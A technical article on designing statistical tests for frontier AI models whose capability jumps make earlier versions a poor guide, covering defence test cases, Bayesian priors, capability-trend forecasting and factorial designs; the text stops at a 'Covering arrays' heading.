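# Designing statistical tests for AI models when earlier versions are a poor guide

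## What testers usually learn from earlier versions

Test and evaluation means running a system under controlled conditions and judging from the results whether it is good enough or safe enough for a decision someone has to make. Armed forces test an aircraft or a missile before they buy it in quantity. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, test each new model before they release it, partly to look for dangerous abilities. In both fields, trials take time and money, and nobody can try a system in every situation it will meet. Statistical test design helps testers decide how many trials to run and under which conditions, and judge how far the results apply beyond those trials.

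Most new systems have a *predecessor*, an earlier version whose test results are available when the new version arrives. In defence testing, planners use these results to estimate how large an effect to expect and how much the measurements will scatter, and they compute the size of the test from those two estimates. They also learn which conditions change the outcome and get a first estimate of how well the new version will perform. These methods work as long as the new version resembles the old one. An AI model can differ from its predecessor by a *capability jump*, a gain larger than the past trend and its scatter would predict, which makes it unclear how much of the old record still applies.

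### Earlier versions in defence testing

DOT&E's *Appendices to the Test Science Roadmap* (2013), a collection of training material and case studies from the Pentagon office that oversees operational tests, gives a simple example of the sample-size problem. Testers want to know whether a new bomb misses its target by more than 3 metres on average. The number of drops they need depends on how widely the misses scatter, which is unknown before the first drop. So they use the figure from a similar older bomb, whose miss distances had a standard deviation of 6 metres. The 3-metre effect is half that standard deviation (a *signal-to-noise ratio* of 0.5), and about 27 drops give a 90% chance of detecting it, with a 10% risk of seeing an effect that is not there. If the new bomb scatters twice as widely as the old one, testers need roughly four times as many drops for the same chance of detection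 and the same risk of a false alarm.

Testers can easily misjudge the signal-to-noise ratio. For the operational test of the Apache Block III helicopter, planners assumed a ratio of 1. Under that assumption, the 28 missions they managed to fly had an 89% chance of revealing a difference between the new helicopter and the old. At a ratio of 0.5, the chance would have been 50%. Mission scores turned out to be very noisy, and the four conditions in the design explained only a fifth of their variation. The analysts concluded that their estimate of the ratio had not been very good.

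The same test shows how testers learn which conditions matter. The planners had varied the aircraft type, the time of day, the type of mission and the support from drones. They found that the scores depended mainly on how well the crews understood the situation around them, so for the next round they proposed varying the quality and timeliness of that information instead. Knowing which conditions matter also helps testers avoid misreading comparisons between versions. When the US Navy tested the mine-detecting sonar of the Virginia-class submarine a second time, average detection seemed to have fallen since the first test. But the two minefields had contained different mixes of mines, and when analysts split the results by type of mine, they found no significant change in the sonar they were comparing.

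Testers often use results from earlier systems informally to make a first estimate of performance. The makers of a new radar for the F-15E fighter predicted how quickly its software would become stable. The programme required 30 hours between software anomalies by the start of full production, but an existing radar on another fighter, which shared 94% of the new radar's software, was doing much worse than that. DOT&E judged the prediction too aggressive.

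The clearest documented case of savings from earlier rounds is the Joint Chemical Agent Detector, a handheld instrument that warns soldiers of chemical weapons. Its configuration kept changing, and between 2006 and 2011 testers put it through four rounds of trials in a chamber where they could set the agent, its concentration, the temperature and the humidity. They used *design of experiments*: choosing before the test which combinations of conditions to run, and how to randomise them, so that the effects of the conditions can be separated. (Cost and the limits of the chamber kept them from randomising fully.)

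In the first round, the testers fitted no statistical model. They tried different agents at different temperatures and humidities, and could hardly compare the results. In the second round, they planned to fit a model but did not quite trust it, so they repeated every combination 16 times and ended up with 10,000 data points, far more than they needed. In the third round, they repeated each combination 6 times, collected fewer than 1,000 data points, and could still do the same analysis.

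The small test was defensible because the evaluators knew the signal-to-noise ratio. In one plan for the chamber trials, the chance of detecting an effect of temperature was 32% at a ratio of 0.5, 85% at a ratio of 1 and almost 100% at a ratio of 2. A planner who does not know the ratio cannot tell whether the test is big enough. DOT&E noted that the evaluators had learned the ratio in the earlier rounds, and that a programme without a good idea of its system's performance may not be able to cut its test in the same way. An evaluator facing a much stronger AI model also lacks a good idea of how it will perform, so the same caveat applies.

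### A running example

Suppose an AI developer has a rule that it must apply stricter safeguards if a new model's success rate on a certain class of dangerous tasks is 20% or more. The 20% is the *decision threshold*, the success rate at which the developer must act differently. The previous model attempted 100 such tasks and solved 10.

Each task is an *item*, and each attempt at it by the model is a *run*; here the model had one run per item. The *success rate* is the probability that the model solves an item. The rate on these 100 items is a different quantity from the rate on all tasks of their kind, so a tester has to decide in advance which one is the *estimand*, the exact quantity the test is meant to estimate. The developer's rule is about a class of tasks, so the estimand is the rate over the whole class, and the 100 items serve as a random sample from it.

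The observed rate of 10% is therefore only an estimate, and a *confidence interval* shows how far off it may be. For 10 successes in 100, the 95% interval runs from 4.9% to 17.6% (by the exact Clopper–Pearson method). The 95% describes the method. If testers repeatedly drew new samples of 100 items and built an interval from each, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

To turn such data into a decision, testers usually set up a *null hypothesis*, a claim they keep unless the results contradict it strongly enough. The *type I error* rate is the chance of rejecting a null hypothesis that is true, and *power* is the chance of rejecting one that is false. Much depends on which claim testers choose as the null hypothesis. For safety-related thresholds, such as those for parachutes and body armour, DOT&E's trainers propose assuming that the system fails unless the test results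 show otherwise. In the AI case, the equivalent null hypothesis is that the model's success rate is 20% or more. With 100 items and a type I error rate of at most 5%, the developer may reject this hypothesis and skip the stricter safeguards only if the model solves 13 items or fewer, so the predecessor passed with 10.

For an upgrade of a system that already met its requirement, the same trainers describe the reverse arrangement, in which testers assume that the new version is as good as the old and look for signs of serious decline. One drawback they list is that a system easily passes such a test when there are few trials, which gives its managers a reason to shrink the test. The AI equivalent would be to assume that the new model's true success rate is still below 20%, like its predecessor's, until evidence shows otherwise. With only ten items, the evaluator would have to see at least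 five successes before raising the alarm at the 5% level, and would miss a model with a true rate of 30% about 85% of the time.

Unlike the type I error rate, power depends on the new model's true rate, which is unknown. If that rate is 10%, the 100-item test clears the model 88% of the time. If it is 15%, which is still below the threshold, the test clears the model only 35% of the time, and the developer will probably impose safeguards that its own rule does not require. Planners normally use the earlier model to estimate the true rate when they choose the number of items. A planner who expects the new model to perform like the old one will think 100 items are enough, so a misleading predecessor can result in a test that is too small.

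### Prior, posterior and exchangeability

Bayesian statistics offers a more direct way to use the past. The tester describes what is known about the success rate before the test by a probability distribution, the *prior*, and combines it with the new results to get another distribution, the *posterior*. For success rates the convenient choice is the Beta distribution. Write *p* for the success rate. The density of Beta(*a*, *b*) is proportional to *p*^(*a*−1) × (1−*p*)^(*b*−1), and the probability of *s* successes in *n* runs is proportional to *p*^*s* × (1−*p*)^(*n*−*s*). Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so the posterior is again a Beta distribution:

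Beta(*a*, *b*) → Beta(*a* + *s*, *b* + *n* − *s*)

Each success adds one to the beta distribution's first parameter, and each failure adds one to its second. A tester who knew nothing about the predecessor might start with a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), under which every rate between 0 and 100% is equally plausible. After 10 successes and 90 failures, the posterior is Beta(11, 91). Its mean is 11/102, or 10.8%, and its central 95% lies between about 5.6% and 17.5%, close to the confidence interval. Unlike a confidence interval, the posterior also gives the probability that the true rate falls in a particular range. Given this prior and these results, the probability that the predecessor's true rate is 20% or more is about 0.5%.

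Using Beta(11, 91) as the prior for the next model would be *borrowing*, which means using results from predecessors to make conclusions about the new model more precise. The simplest justification is *exchangeability*, the assumption that, before seeing results, nothing distinguishes one model's success rate from another's, so all of them can be treated as draws from one population.

A study of the Stryker, an army vehicle that comes in several variants, shows what this assumption makes possible and what it requires. The analysts had records for eight variants and wanted to estimate the average distance each could drive before a breakdown serious enough to end its mission. In the operational test, where ordinary soldiers drove, the commander's vehicle covered 8,494 miles with one such breakdown. From that result alone, the 95% interval for the average distance ran from about 1,500 miles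 to 335,000. The medical evacuation vehicle had no such breakdowns in 1,967 miles, so the analysts could not compute an average from its operational test alone. They added data from the earlier developmental tests, in which experienced technicians had driven seven of the variants. In one version of the analysis, they also assumed the variants' breakdown rates were exchangeable, treating them as draws from a common population whose spread they estimated from the data. This gave them an estimate even for the medical vehicle. Adding the developmental data shortened the intervals by 60% on average.

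The analysts still accounted for the difference between the two kinds of test. They knew the vehicles would break down more often when used by soldiers on operational courses than when used by technicians, so they included that difference in the model and estimated that it cut the distance between breakdowns by 37%. They could estimate it because most variants had gone through both kinds of test. This was a proof of concept. The analysts wrote that, at the time, DOT&E in most cases based its reliability figures only on operational data.

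The known difference is harder to handle with successive AI models. Before testing, an evaluator usually knows that the new model came later and that its developer spent more on training it. That is enough reason to treat its success rate differently from its predecessor's. The evaluator could adjust for the difference, as the Stryker analysts did, if its size were known, but the test is needed to measure the size of the latest gain.

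### What is missing for AI

The defence establishment has examined whether its usual testing methods work for AI and found large gaps. A committee heard from an official of DOT&E, the office that had taught the methods above, for the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Department of the Air Force (DAF). The official said that there were almost no historical studies of military AI tests to draw on, and that the office's "tried-and-true" test designs were insufficient for AI but it had no equally proven replacements. The official also said the office could not answer the question "How much testing is enough?" The committee found that the office had not yet published formal guidance on testing AI for the whole department.

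The committee expected that, in most cases, later versions of an AI model already in service would need a shorter test, depending on how much had changed. It based this expectation partly on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme best known for software that recognises objects in images. An update to such software revises a known tool for a known task, much like a new configuration of the chemical detector, and the committee's reasoning is sound for that case. The reasoning applies less well to a new frontier model, where the changes are large and their scope is hard to state in advance.

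The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains in more technical detail why it is harder to generalise from particular tests of machine-learning models. The models can react sharply to small changes in their input, their behaviour depends on their training data in complicated ways, and developers change their configuration quickly. In design of experiments, testers try a limited number of combinations and interpolate the rest, assuming that performance changes continuously and that the scatter at the tested points limits the error in between. Where machine-learning systems break this assumption, the method makes them look more predictable than they are and misses their worst behaviour.

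Conventional systems have abrupt changes too, but engineers generally know where to expect them. Physics predicts that an aircraft may behave differently near Mach 1, the speed of sound, so engineers can place trials there. The Department of Defense points out that for most machine-learning systems, no theory predicts where such changes will occur. It thinks testers might still use designed experiments to measure average performance, with a separate adversarial search for the worst cases. It says that testing generative AI, which includes today's frontier models, is still "in its infancy" as a discipline, partly because these models can do things nobody explicitly trained them to do.

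Access to the model and its training might supply some of the missing knowledge. In *Digital Engineering Enhanced T&E of Learning-Based Systems*, Freeman, Wach and colleagues (2023) note that engineers have always relied on stand-ins, such as prototypes and simulated environments, before the real system was available. They propose using Bayesian methods to combine results from successive test phases. Their main hypothesis is that testers need fewer samples if they have access to the model, and fewer still if they can also see the training algorithm and training data. This would matter a good deal to an AI developer, who has all three. It remains a hypothesis because their pilot scenarios, which used football footage and road traffic in place of a battlefield, did not measure how much this access reduces the number of samples needed.

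### What survives a capability jump

Of what testers learn from earlier versions, knowledge of which conditions affect performance carries over best. If the predecessor solved more tasks with a code interpreter or a larger computing budget, an evaluator has good reason to vary both again. Both are part of *elicitation*, the use of prompts, tools, computing budget and training to bring out a model's full ability. But conditions that made no difference to the predecessor may matter for the new model. A model that cannot take the first step of a task gains little from ten times the computing budget, while a stronger model may use the same budget to solve the task. Evaluators therefore have reason to check such conditions again before dropping them.

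When earlier versions are a poor guide, the evaluator can still put a limit on one of the numbers needed to choose a sample size, the variance. A single pass-or-fail run on a randomly chosen item has a variance of *p*(1−*p*), where *p* is the model's success rate. That is 0.09 at a success rate of 10%, 0.16 at 20%, and never more than 0.25 for any model. This limit leaves the evaluator better off than the tester of the bomb. But the evaluator can no longer predict the expected effect, which here is the distance between the new model's true rate and the threshold, and so has no firm idea of the test's power.

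When the earlier version is a poor guide, the prior is the most affected. If the evaluator carries Beta(11, 91) over unchanged, the predecessor's 100 results count for as much as 100 results from the new model and pull the estimate towards 10%. If the new model is much stronger, this makes the evaluator more likely to conclude that the stricter safeguards are unnecessary. Statisticians can discount old data to limit this error, but the right discount depends on how often, and by how much, new models depart from the trend of their predecessors.

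## How well earlier models predict the next one

If each new model gains about as much as the last few did, an evaluator can extend the trend and use the result as a prior, but this prior will be too low for any model that gains far more, which is where the test matters most. From 2023 to 2026, overall capability mostly followed straight lines, with at least two sudden steps, while success rates on individual hard tasks changed much more abruptly.

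### A common scale for different models

No single benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) can show a long trend, because weak models score near zero on it and strong ones near 100%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore combines about 40 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ, and each benchmark *j* a difficulty *b*ⱼ and a slope *a*ⱼ. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

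σ(*a*ⱼ(θᵢ − *b*ⱼ)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

This S-shaped curve is flat while the model is much too weak for the benchmark, steep where ability and difficulty are about equal, and flat again once the model solves nearly everything. A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all known scores, so two models can be compared even if nobody ran them on the same benchmarks. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

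### Epoch AI's study of acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, is the most careful public test of whether progress has been smooth. It covers four measures of capability:

- the Capabilities Index;
- the logarithm of the "time horizon" published by the evaluator METR, which is the length of task a model completes half the time;
- an index built in the same way from mathematics benchmarks alone;
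- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models get five attempts to submit working machine-learning code and have no outside tools.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas below, *y* is the score and *t* is years since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | *y* = *a* + *bt* | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A step and a change of pace |
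| Piecewise line | One line, or a line with one break if the data justify it | At most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented line | *y* = *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | *y* = *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* > 1 | Acceleration that depends on *p* |
| Exponential | *y* = *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | Growth in proportion to size |
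| Hyperbolic | *y* = *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Infinite capability at a finite date |

A flexible curve can fit the past closely and still forecast badly, so the researchers scored the curves on data they had held back. For the Capabilities Index, they used *expanding-window validation*. They first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and predicted all later scores, then added one more observation, refitted, and repeated this to the end of the data. They had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly by their average error over the following six months. They reached the same broad conclusions with four different ways of preparing the data, one of which used only models that set a record on release.

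On the first three measures, progress had clearly sped up, and the reasoning split gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, arrived in September 2024. Performance jumped once with their arrival, and they then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On any one measure, several accelerating curves forecast nearly as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line forecast best. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on work under such tight limits, but also notes that it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect. The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily train models by trial and error. Progress on dangerous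 tasks that are hard to grade may have followed a different path.

The winning curve depends on knowing which models are reasoning models, a distinction nobody could have made before the first one appeared. Its success is good evidence that progress was regular within each period, but it does not help evaluators foresee the next change of period.

In a later analysis, with data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models gained 14 index points a year, against 6 for the best non-reasoning models. On 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, the line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for non-reasoning models was at 132.6. The step of 4.7 points equals almost nine months of progress at the non-reasoning pace. The date of the break is uncertain. In an earlier analysis, with models up to December 2025, Epoch AI put it in April 2024 and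 estimated that the pace rose by 90%.

### The jump to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, keeps its own version of the index that adds internal benchmarks, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch's public ones. In the April 2026 system card released with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used this index to look for acceleration. It fitted one line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, then divided the later slope by the earlier. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of the three preceding models marked the break. A wide range is expected because a break at the latest of the three leaves only two models on the second line.

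The distance from the old trend is easier to interpret. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) measures it from a line through eight record-setting Claude models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or roughly five months of progress. Opus 4.7, released nine days after Mythos Preview, was only 1 point above the line, within the error bars.

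The most recent model is not always the best guide to the next. On a set of 11 evaluations that Anthropic used for both, Mythos Preview scored 158.3 and Opus 4.7, the later model, scored 154.1. The older Opus models were a better guide to Opus 4.7 than Mythos Preview, which would have led an evaluator to expect far too much.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5, the next record-setting Claude model, was about as far above the old trend line as Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview had marked the start of a faster trend, Mythos 5 should have been further above the line. Mythos Preview scored 158.9 and Mythos 5, two months later, scored 161.3. The old pace of 13.6 points a year would add 2.3 points in two months, which accounts for almost the whole difference. After the jump, the best forecast was the latest Mythos score plus growth at the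 old rate. The old line, fitted to the models up to Opus 4.6, would have been about six points too low.

These estimates have wide margins. The 95% interval for Mythos 5 runs from 157.3 to 165.4. Anthropic also found that most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which left few that could pin down its score. It said that a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could raise or lower the result. The company attributed the jump to specific research advances that people made without much help from AI. It did not publish the details, so outsiders cannot judge how often similar advances might occur.

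### Single tasks move more abruptly

An index averages over many tasks, but an evaluator usually has to decide about a few. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the success rate rose from 67% to 83% on CyberGym, a benchmark that asks a model to reproduce 1,507 known software flaws. The gain was much larger on a related skill, turning flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.6 had done this only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic made the task into a formal test of 250 trials, Mythos Preview succeeded in 70.8% of them.

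A model can succeed at a task that every earlier model failed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, uses "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. According to the essay *How good is Mythos?*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of one range in at least one of ten attempts. An evaluator who had counted only complete break-ins would have recorded zero for every earlier model, and so would have had no trend to extend. The earlier record would look the same even if the next model had succeeded in every attempt.

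### Are the jumps artefacts of the metric?

Researchers have argued for years about whether sudden jumps in ability are real or come from how testers score the results. The argument began with comparisons of small and large models from the same period. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei et al. (2022) collected tasks on which models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, then did much better. They called these abilities emergent and held that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the apparent jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic answers, performance improved smoothly with model size.

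Their argument rests on arithmetic. If a task has *k* independent steps, the model gets each one right with probability *q*, and one mistake ruins the attempt, the success rate is *q*^*k*. If the 32 steps of the UK institute's range were independent, a model with 90% reliability per step would complete them all 3% of the time. At 95% the rate would be 19%, and at 99% it would be 72%. Real steps are not independent, since a model can retry or find another route, but the example shows how a gradual gain in reliability per step can look like a jump in the success rate.

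The Firefox test is a modern check, because Anthropic scored it both ways. The table lists three models in order of capability, though Mythos Preview was released first. Partial success means at least gaining control of a processor register, a step towards a full attack. *Log-odds* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the success rate, and they rise in a straight line with ability if the S-shaped curve is right.

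| Model | Anthropic's index (11 evaluations) | At least partial success | Full attack | Log-odds of full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 154.1 | 35.2% | 1.2% | −4.4 |
| Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | 68.8% | 8.8% | −2.3 |
| Mythos Preview | 158.3 | 86.8% | 70.8% | 0.9 |

The rate of full attacks rises about eightfold with each step in the table, but the log-odds rise fairly steadily, by about 1.5 per index point between the two Opus models and 1.2 per point from Opus 4.8 to Mythos Preview. Three models are too few to establish a law, but the pattern is consistent with ability growing gradually while the success rate passed through the steep part of its curve. Partial credit would also have given a warning, since a model that completed the full attack in only 1.2% of trials was already getting part of the way in 35%.

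This explanation does not remove the evaluator's problem. The developer's rule in the running example concerns the share of tasks a model solves, and the model either solves a task or fails it. A rise from 1% to 71% crosses the 20% threshold whatever the cause. Scoring also does not explain every jump. Mythos Preview departed from the trend on the index itself, whose method already allows for the S-shaped curves of the individual benchmarks.

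The critics' argument does provide a better scale for forecasting, which is log-odds. Going from a 10% success rate to 20% takes a rise of 0.81 in log-odds. If log-odds rise as steeply with the index as they did on the Firefox test, that requires a gain of about 0.6 index points, or two to three weeks at Anthropic's old pace of 13.6 points a year. If they rise by only 0.1 per point, it requires eight points, or about seven months. The evaluator needs to estimate this slope, which is possible only if several earlier models attempted tasks of the same kind and solved some of them.

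### From a trend to a predictive distribution

A *predictive distribution* gives the probability of each possible result for an untested model. The simplest version is centred on the trend line and takes its spread from the scatter of past models around that line. This version is too narrow, and Epoch's data show by how much.

A straight line through the 13 record-setting reasoning models in the September 2026 analysis leaves a residual standard deviation of 1.16 points. Extended to 3 December 2026, the line reaches 168.8. If scatter were the only source of error, a 90% interval would be 168.8 ± 1.9. But 13 models determine neither the line nor the scatter exactly. The standard formula for predicting a new observation at time *t*\* allows for both:

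ŷ(*t*\*) ± *c* · *s* · √(1 + 1/*n* + (*t*\* − *t̄*)²/Σ(*t*ᵢ − *t̄*)²)

ŷ is the height of the line, *s* is the residual standard deviation, *n* is the number of past models and *t̄* is their average date. The multiplier *c* comes from Student's *t* distribution with *n* − 2 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution because *s* is an estimate. Under the root, the 1 accounts for the new model's own scatter, 1/*n* for uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope. The last term grows as the forecast goes further ahead, so the interval widens to ± 2.6 for 3 December.

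The index scores are estimates too, so Epoch AI recomputed the index on 500 randomly resampled versions of its data, fitted a line to each, and averaged the 500 predictive distributions. The resulting 90% interval for the same date runs from 165.2 to 175.0. It is two and a half times as wide as the interval from scatter alone and extends further upwards than downwards.

This interval applies only to the next model that sets a record, and many releases do not set one. Claude Fable 5 led the index in June 2026, and none of the models that Epoch AI lists from then until mid-August beat it. The interval also assumes that the current trend continues, so it makes no allowance for another jump like the one in 2024. An evaluator can allow for such a jump by mixing two distributions, one for an ordinary gain and one for a jump. Anthropic's ten record-setting models up to Mythos 5 provide a rough weight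 for the mixture. One of the nine gains between successive models was a clear jump, which with a uniform prior gives Beta(2, 9) for the probability of a jump, with a mean of 18% and a 95% interval from 3% to 45%.

In the running example, the predecessor solved 10 of 100 tasks. Suppose the new model arrives half a year later, when the trend predicts a gain of 7 index points, and the slope estimated from older models is 0.1 in log-odds per point, with a standard error of 0.05. The expected log-odds are then −2.20 + 0.70 = −1.50, or a success rate of 18%. The table adds one source of uncertainty at a time, assuming that the errors are independent and normal on the log-odds scale and that a jump adds 5.8 points, as it did for Mythos Preview.

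| Uncertainty included | 95% range for the success rate | Chance of 20% or more | Chance of 40% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter of models around the trend | 15–22% | 17% | under 0.1% |
| Also sampling error in the predecessor's 10 of 100 | 10–31% | 38% | 0.1% |
| Also uncertainty in the trend line and the slope | 8–38% | 41% | 1.5% |
| Also an 18% chance of a jump | 8–48% | 47% | 6% |

If the evaluator instead carried over the predecessor's results unchanged, as Beta(11, 91), the chance of a rate of 20% or more would be about 0.5%. The expected gain accounts for much of the difference, and the wider spread for the rest. The possible jump hardly changes the chance of reaching the threshold, but it makes a rate of 40% or more about four times as likely. A developer who must prepare safeguards for the worst plausible model should therefore pay close attention to the probability assigned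 to a jump, which is also the input with the least evidence behind it.

### Checking the forecasts against the past

An evaluator can test a trend-based forecasting method on models whose scores are already known. For each model, the evaluator hides its score and all later ones, fits the trend to the earlier scores, and computes a 90% prediction interval for the score at the model's release date. If the method is sound, about 90% of these intervals should contain the actual score.

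The hidden data should include everything the evaluator could not have known at the time. That includes later revisions to index scores, which change whenever new models and benchmarks are added. Gemini 3 Pro was about two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in the data behind Epoch's earlier analysis, but slightly behind by September 2026. For its check on Mythos Preview, Anthropic therefore recomputed the whole index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears.

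The scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026 allow a simpler check. Starting with the first five record-setting reasoning models, an evaluator can forecast the score of each of the next eight in turn. Intervals from the formula above contain seven of the eight scores and narrowly miss that of GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out in April 2026. Intervals based on scatter alone contain six. Both results are compatible with 90% coverage, but eight forecasts are too few to estimate coverage precisely. Even eight out of eight would be compatible with a true coverage of only 69%.

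All eight forecasts also fall within the reasoning period. A forecast from before that period into it fails badly. A line fitted through the five record-setting models from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives a 90% interval of 125.6 to 132.8 for 12 September 2024. OpenAI released o1-mini that day, and it scored 136.6.

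## Choosing the test conditions

A model's success rate depends on how the evaluator runs the model. The same model may solve 15% of a set of tasks with a small computing budget and few tools, and 35% with more of both. The evaluator has to find out again which settings matter for a much stronger model, and can use methods from design of experiments to do so with a limited number of runs.

A *factor* is a condition that may change the result, and its *levels* are the values the tester tries. In the running example, suppose the evaluator suspects five factors and gives each of them two levels:

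| Factor | Low level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| A. Prompt format | Short instruction | Detailed instruction with an example |
| B. Agent software | Simple loop | The program that suited the predecessor best |
| C. Tools | Command line only | Command line and specialised tools |
| D. Token budget | 1 million | 8 million |
| E. Number of attempts | One answer per run | Up to five answers per run |

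Agent software, which many papers call a scaffold or harness, gives the model its instructions, carries out its tool calls and trims the conversation when it grows too long. The token budget limits how much text the model may read and write in one run. At the high level of factor E, a run counts as a success if any of the five answers is right.

### Changing several factors at once

Many testers start from a baseline and change one factor at a time. This can miss effects that appear only when two factors change together. DOT&E's training course has an example with 16 missile shots and four factors: old or new missile, range, altitude and airspeed. The testers fired one shot in every combination, which is called a *full factorial design*. At long range and high speed, the shots missed by about four times as much as in the other three combinations of range and speed, which hardly differed.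 A tester who started at short range and low speed and changed one factor at a time would have concluded that neither range nor speed mattered. Statisticians say there is an *interaction* when the effect of one factor depends on the level of another.

This kind of interaction could lead to the wrong decision in the running example. Suppose the new model solves 15% of the tasks at baseline, 15% with better tools, 15% with a larger token budget, and 35% with both. An evaluator who changes one factor at a time sees only rates below the 20% threshold, so the developer skips the stricter safeguards.

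A change can also look useful on its own but add nothing when combined with others. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five changes to how small language models are built and trained. One, an "attention gate", clearly reduced the prediction error when added to the plain model, but its average effect over 16 combinations with the other changes was indistinguishable from zero.

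A factorial design also gets more precision out of the same number of runs. Suppose the evaluator can afford 160 independent runs and the success rate is near 20%, so that each run has a variance of 0.16. Changing one factor at a time takes six conditions, the baseline and five variants, with about 27 runs each. The difference between a variant and the baseline then has a standard error of

√(2 × 0.16/27) ≈ 10.9 percentage points.

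In a factorial design, every run provides information about all five factors. Half of the runs have tools at the high level and half at the low level, and the same holds for each other factor. The *main effect* of a factor, the difference between its two levels averaged over the settings of the others, therefore rests on 80 runs against 80:

√(2 × 0.16/80) ≈ 6.3 percentage points.

The one-at-a-time plan would need 480 runs to match this precision. Giving the baseline a larger share of the 160 runs lowers the standard error only slightly, to about 10.2 points.

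Even with a standard error of 6.3 points, a test with a 5% type I error rate has at least 80% power only for effects of about 18 points or more. To detect a 10-point effect with 80% power, the evaluator would need about 500 runs.

### Running half of the combinations

Five factors (A to E) with two levels each have 32 combinations. A *fractional factorial design* uses a balanced selection of them. We can build a half fraction by coding each low level as −1 and each high level as +1, using every combination of A, B, C and D, and setting E to their product. This gives 16 combinations with ten runs each. One combination has all five factors at the high level, ten have three, and five have only one.

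Testing only these 16 combinations mixes some effects together. Because the product ABCDE is +1 in every combination tested, the sign of A always equals the sign of BCDE. The measured effect of A is therefore the sum of its own effect and the interaction of the other four factors. Likewise, the measured interaction of A and B includes the interaction of C, D and E. Statisticians call such effects *confounded*, and repeating the same 16 combinations cannot separate them.

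If interactions of three or more factors are negligible, the 16 averages from the half fraction are just enough to estimate the overall mean, the five main effects and the ten two-factor interactions. Sengupta used this design, with two training runs per combination. The combination with all five changes had the lowest error both times. But the half fraction contains no combination with four changes, so the experiment could not show whether the best model would have been even better without the attention gate.

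Confounding often arises by accident. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three kinds of agent software on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks. Two shared the same tools, including web search. The third, a simple loop, kept its original tools, which included a web browser instead. A difference between the simple loop and the others could therefore come from the software or from the tools. An evaluator can avoid this by varying the software and the tools separately.

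*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analysed pooled data from public leaderboards and found that most agent software appears in only one benchmark. The data can therefore hardly be used to separate the effect of the software from that of the benchmark. *MedicalHarness* (2026) describes the remedy, a balanced design in which every model runs with every piece of agent software and every random seed.

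### Randomisation and blocking

DOT&E warns testers not to fire all the short-range shots first and the long-range shots last. The crew improves with practice, which would make the weapon look better at long range than it is. Conditions can also change during an AI test, for example when busy servers cause timeouts or someone repairs the agent software halfway through. Evaluators guard against these changes by running the combinations in random order. They can also finish one batch of all the combinations before starting the next, as *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026) did by sending each prompt to a DeepSeek model in each of eight batches.

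Such a batch is a *block*, a group of similar runs within which the tester compares conditions. In AI tests, the most useful block is usually the item, because items differ widely in difficulty. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three models with three kinds of agent software on 642 programming tasks. The task accounted for 32% of the variance in success, the model for 2.7% and the agent software for 0.3%. Most scores were close to the maximum, which left the models and the software little room to differ.

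Suppose items also account for 32% of the variance in the running example, and the factors affect all items about equally. If the evaluator runs ten items in all 16 combinations instead of using 160 different items, differences in difficulty cancel out, and the standard error of a main effect falls from 6.3 to 5.2 points. But ten items represent the class of tasks poorly, so the standard error of the overall success rate rises from 3.2 to 7.6 points.

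A compromise is to run each of 40 items in four combinations, chosen so that every factor appears twice at each level within an item. The standard error stays at 5.2 points for main effects and is 4.4 points for the overall rate. But the evaluator can no longer separate three of the ten two-factor interactions from differences between items.

These figures also assume that the items are independent. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) found that standard methods overcounted the independent prompts in four sets of attack prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6, because many prompts were near-copies. Assigning near-copies to conditions at random largely protects the comparison of conditions, but the overall success rate is still less certain than the number of items suggests.

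### Covering arrays

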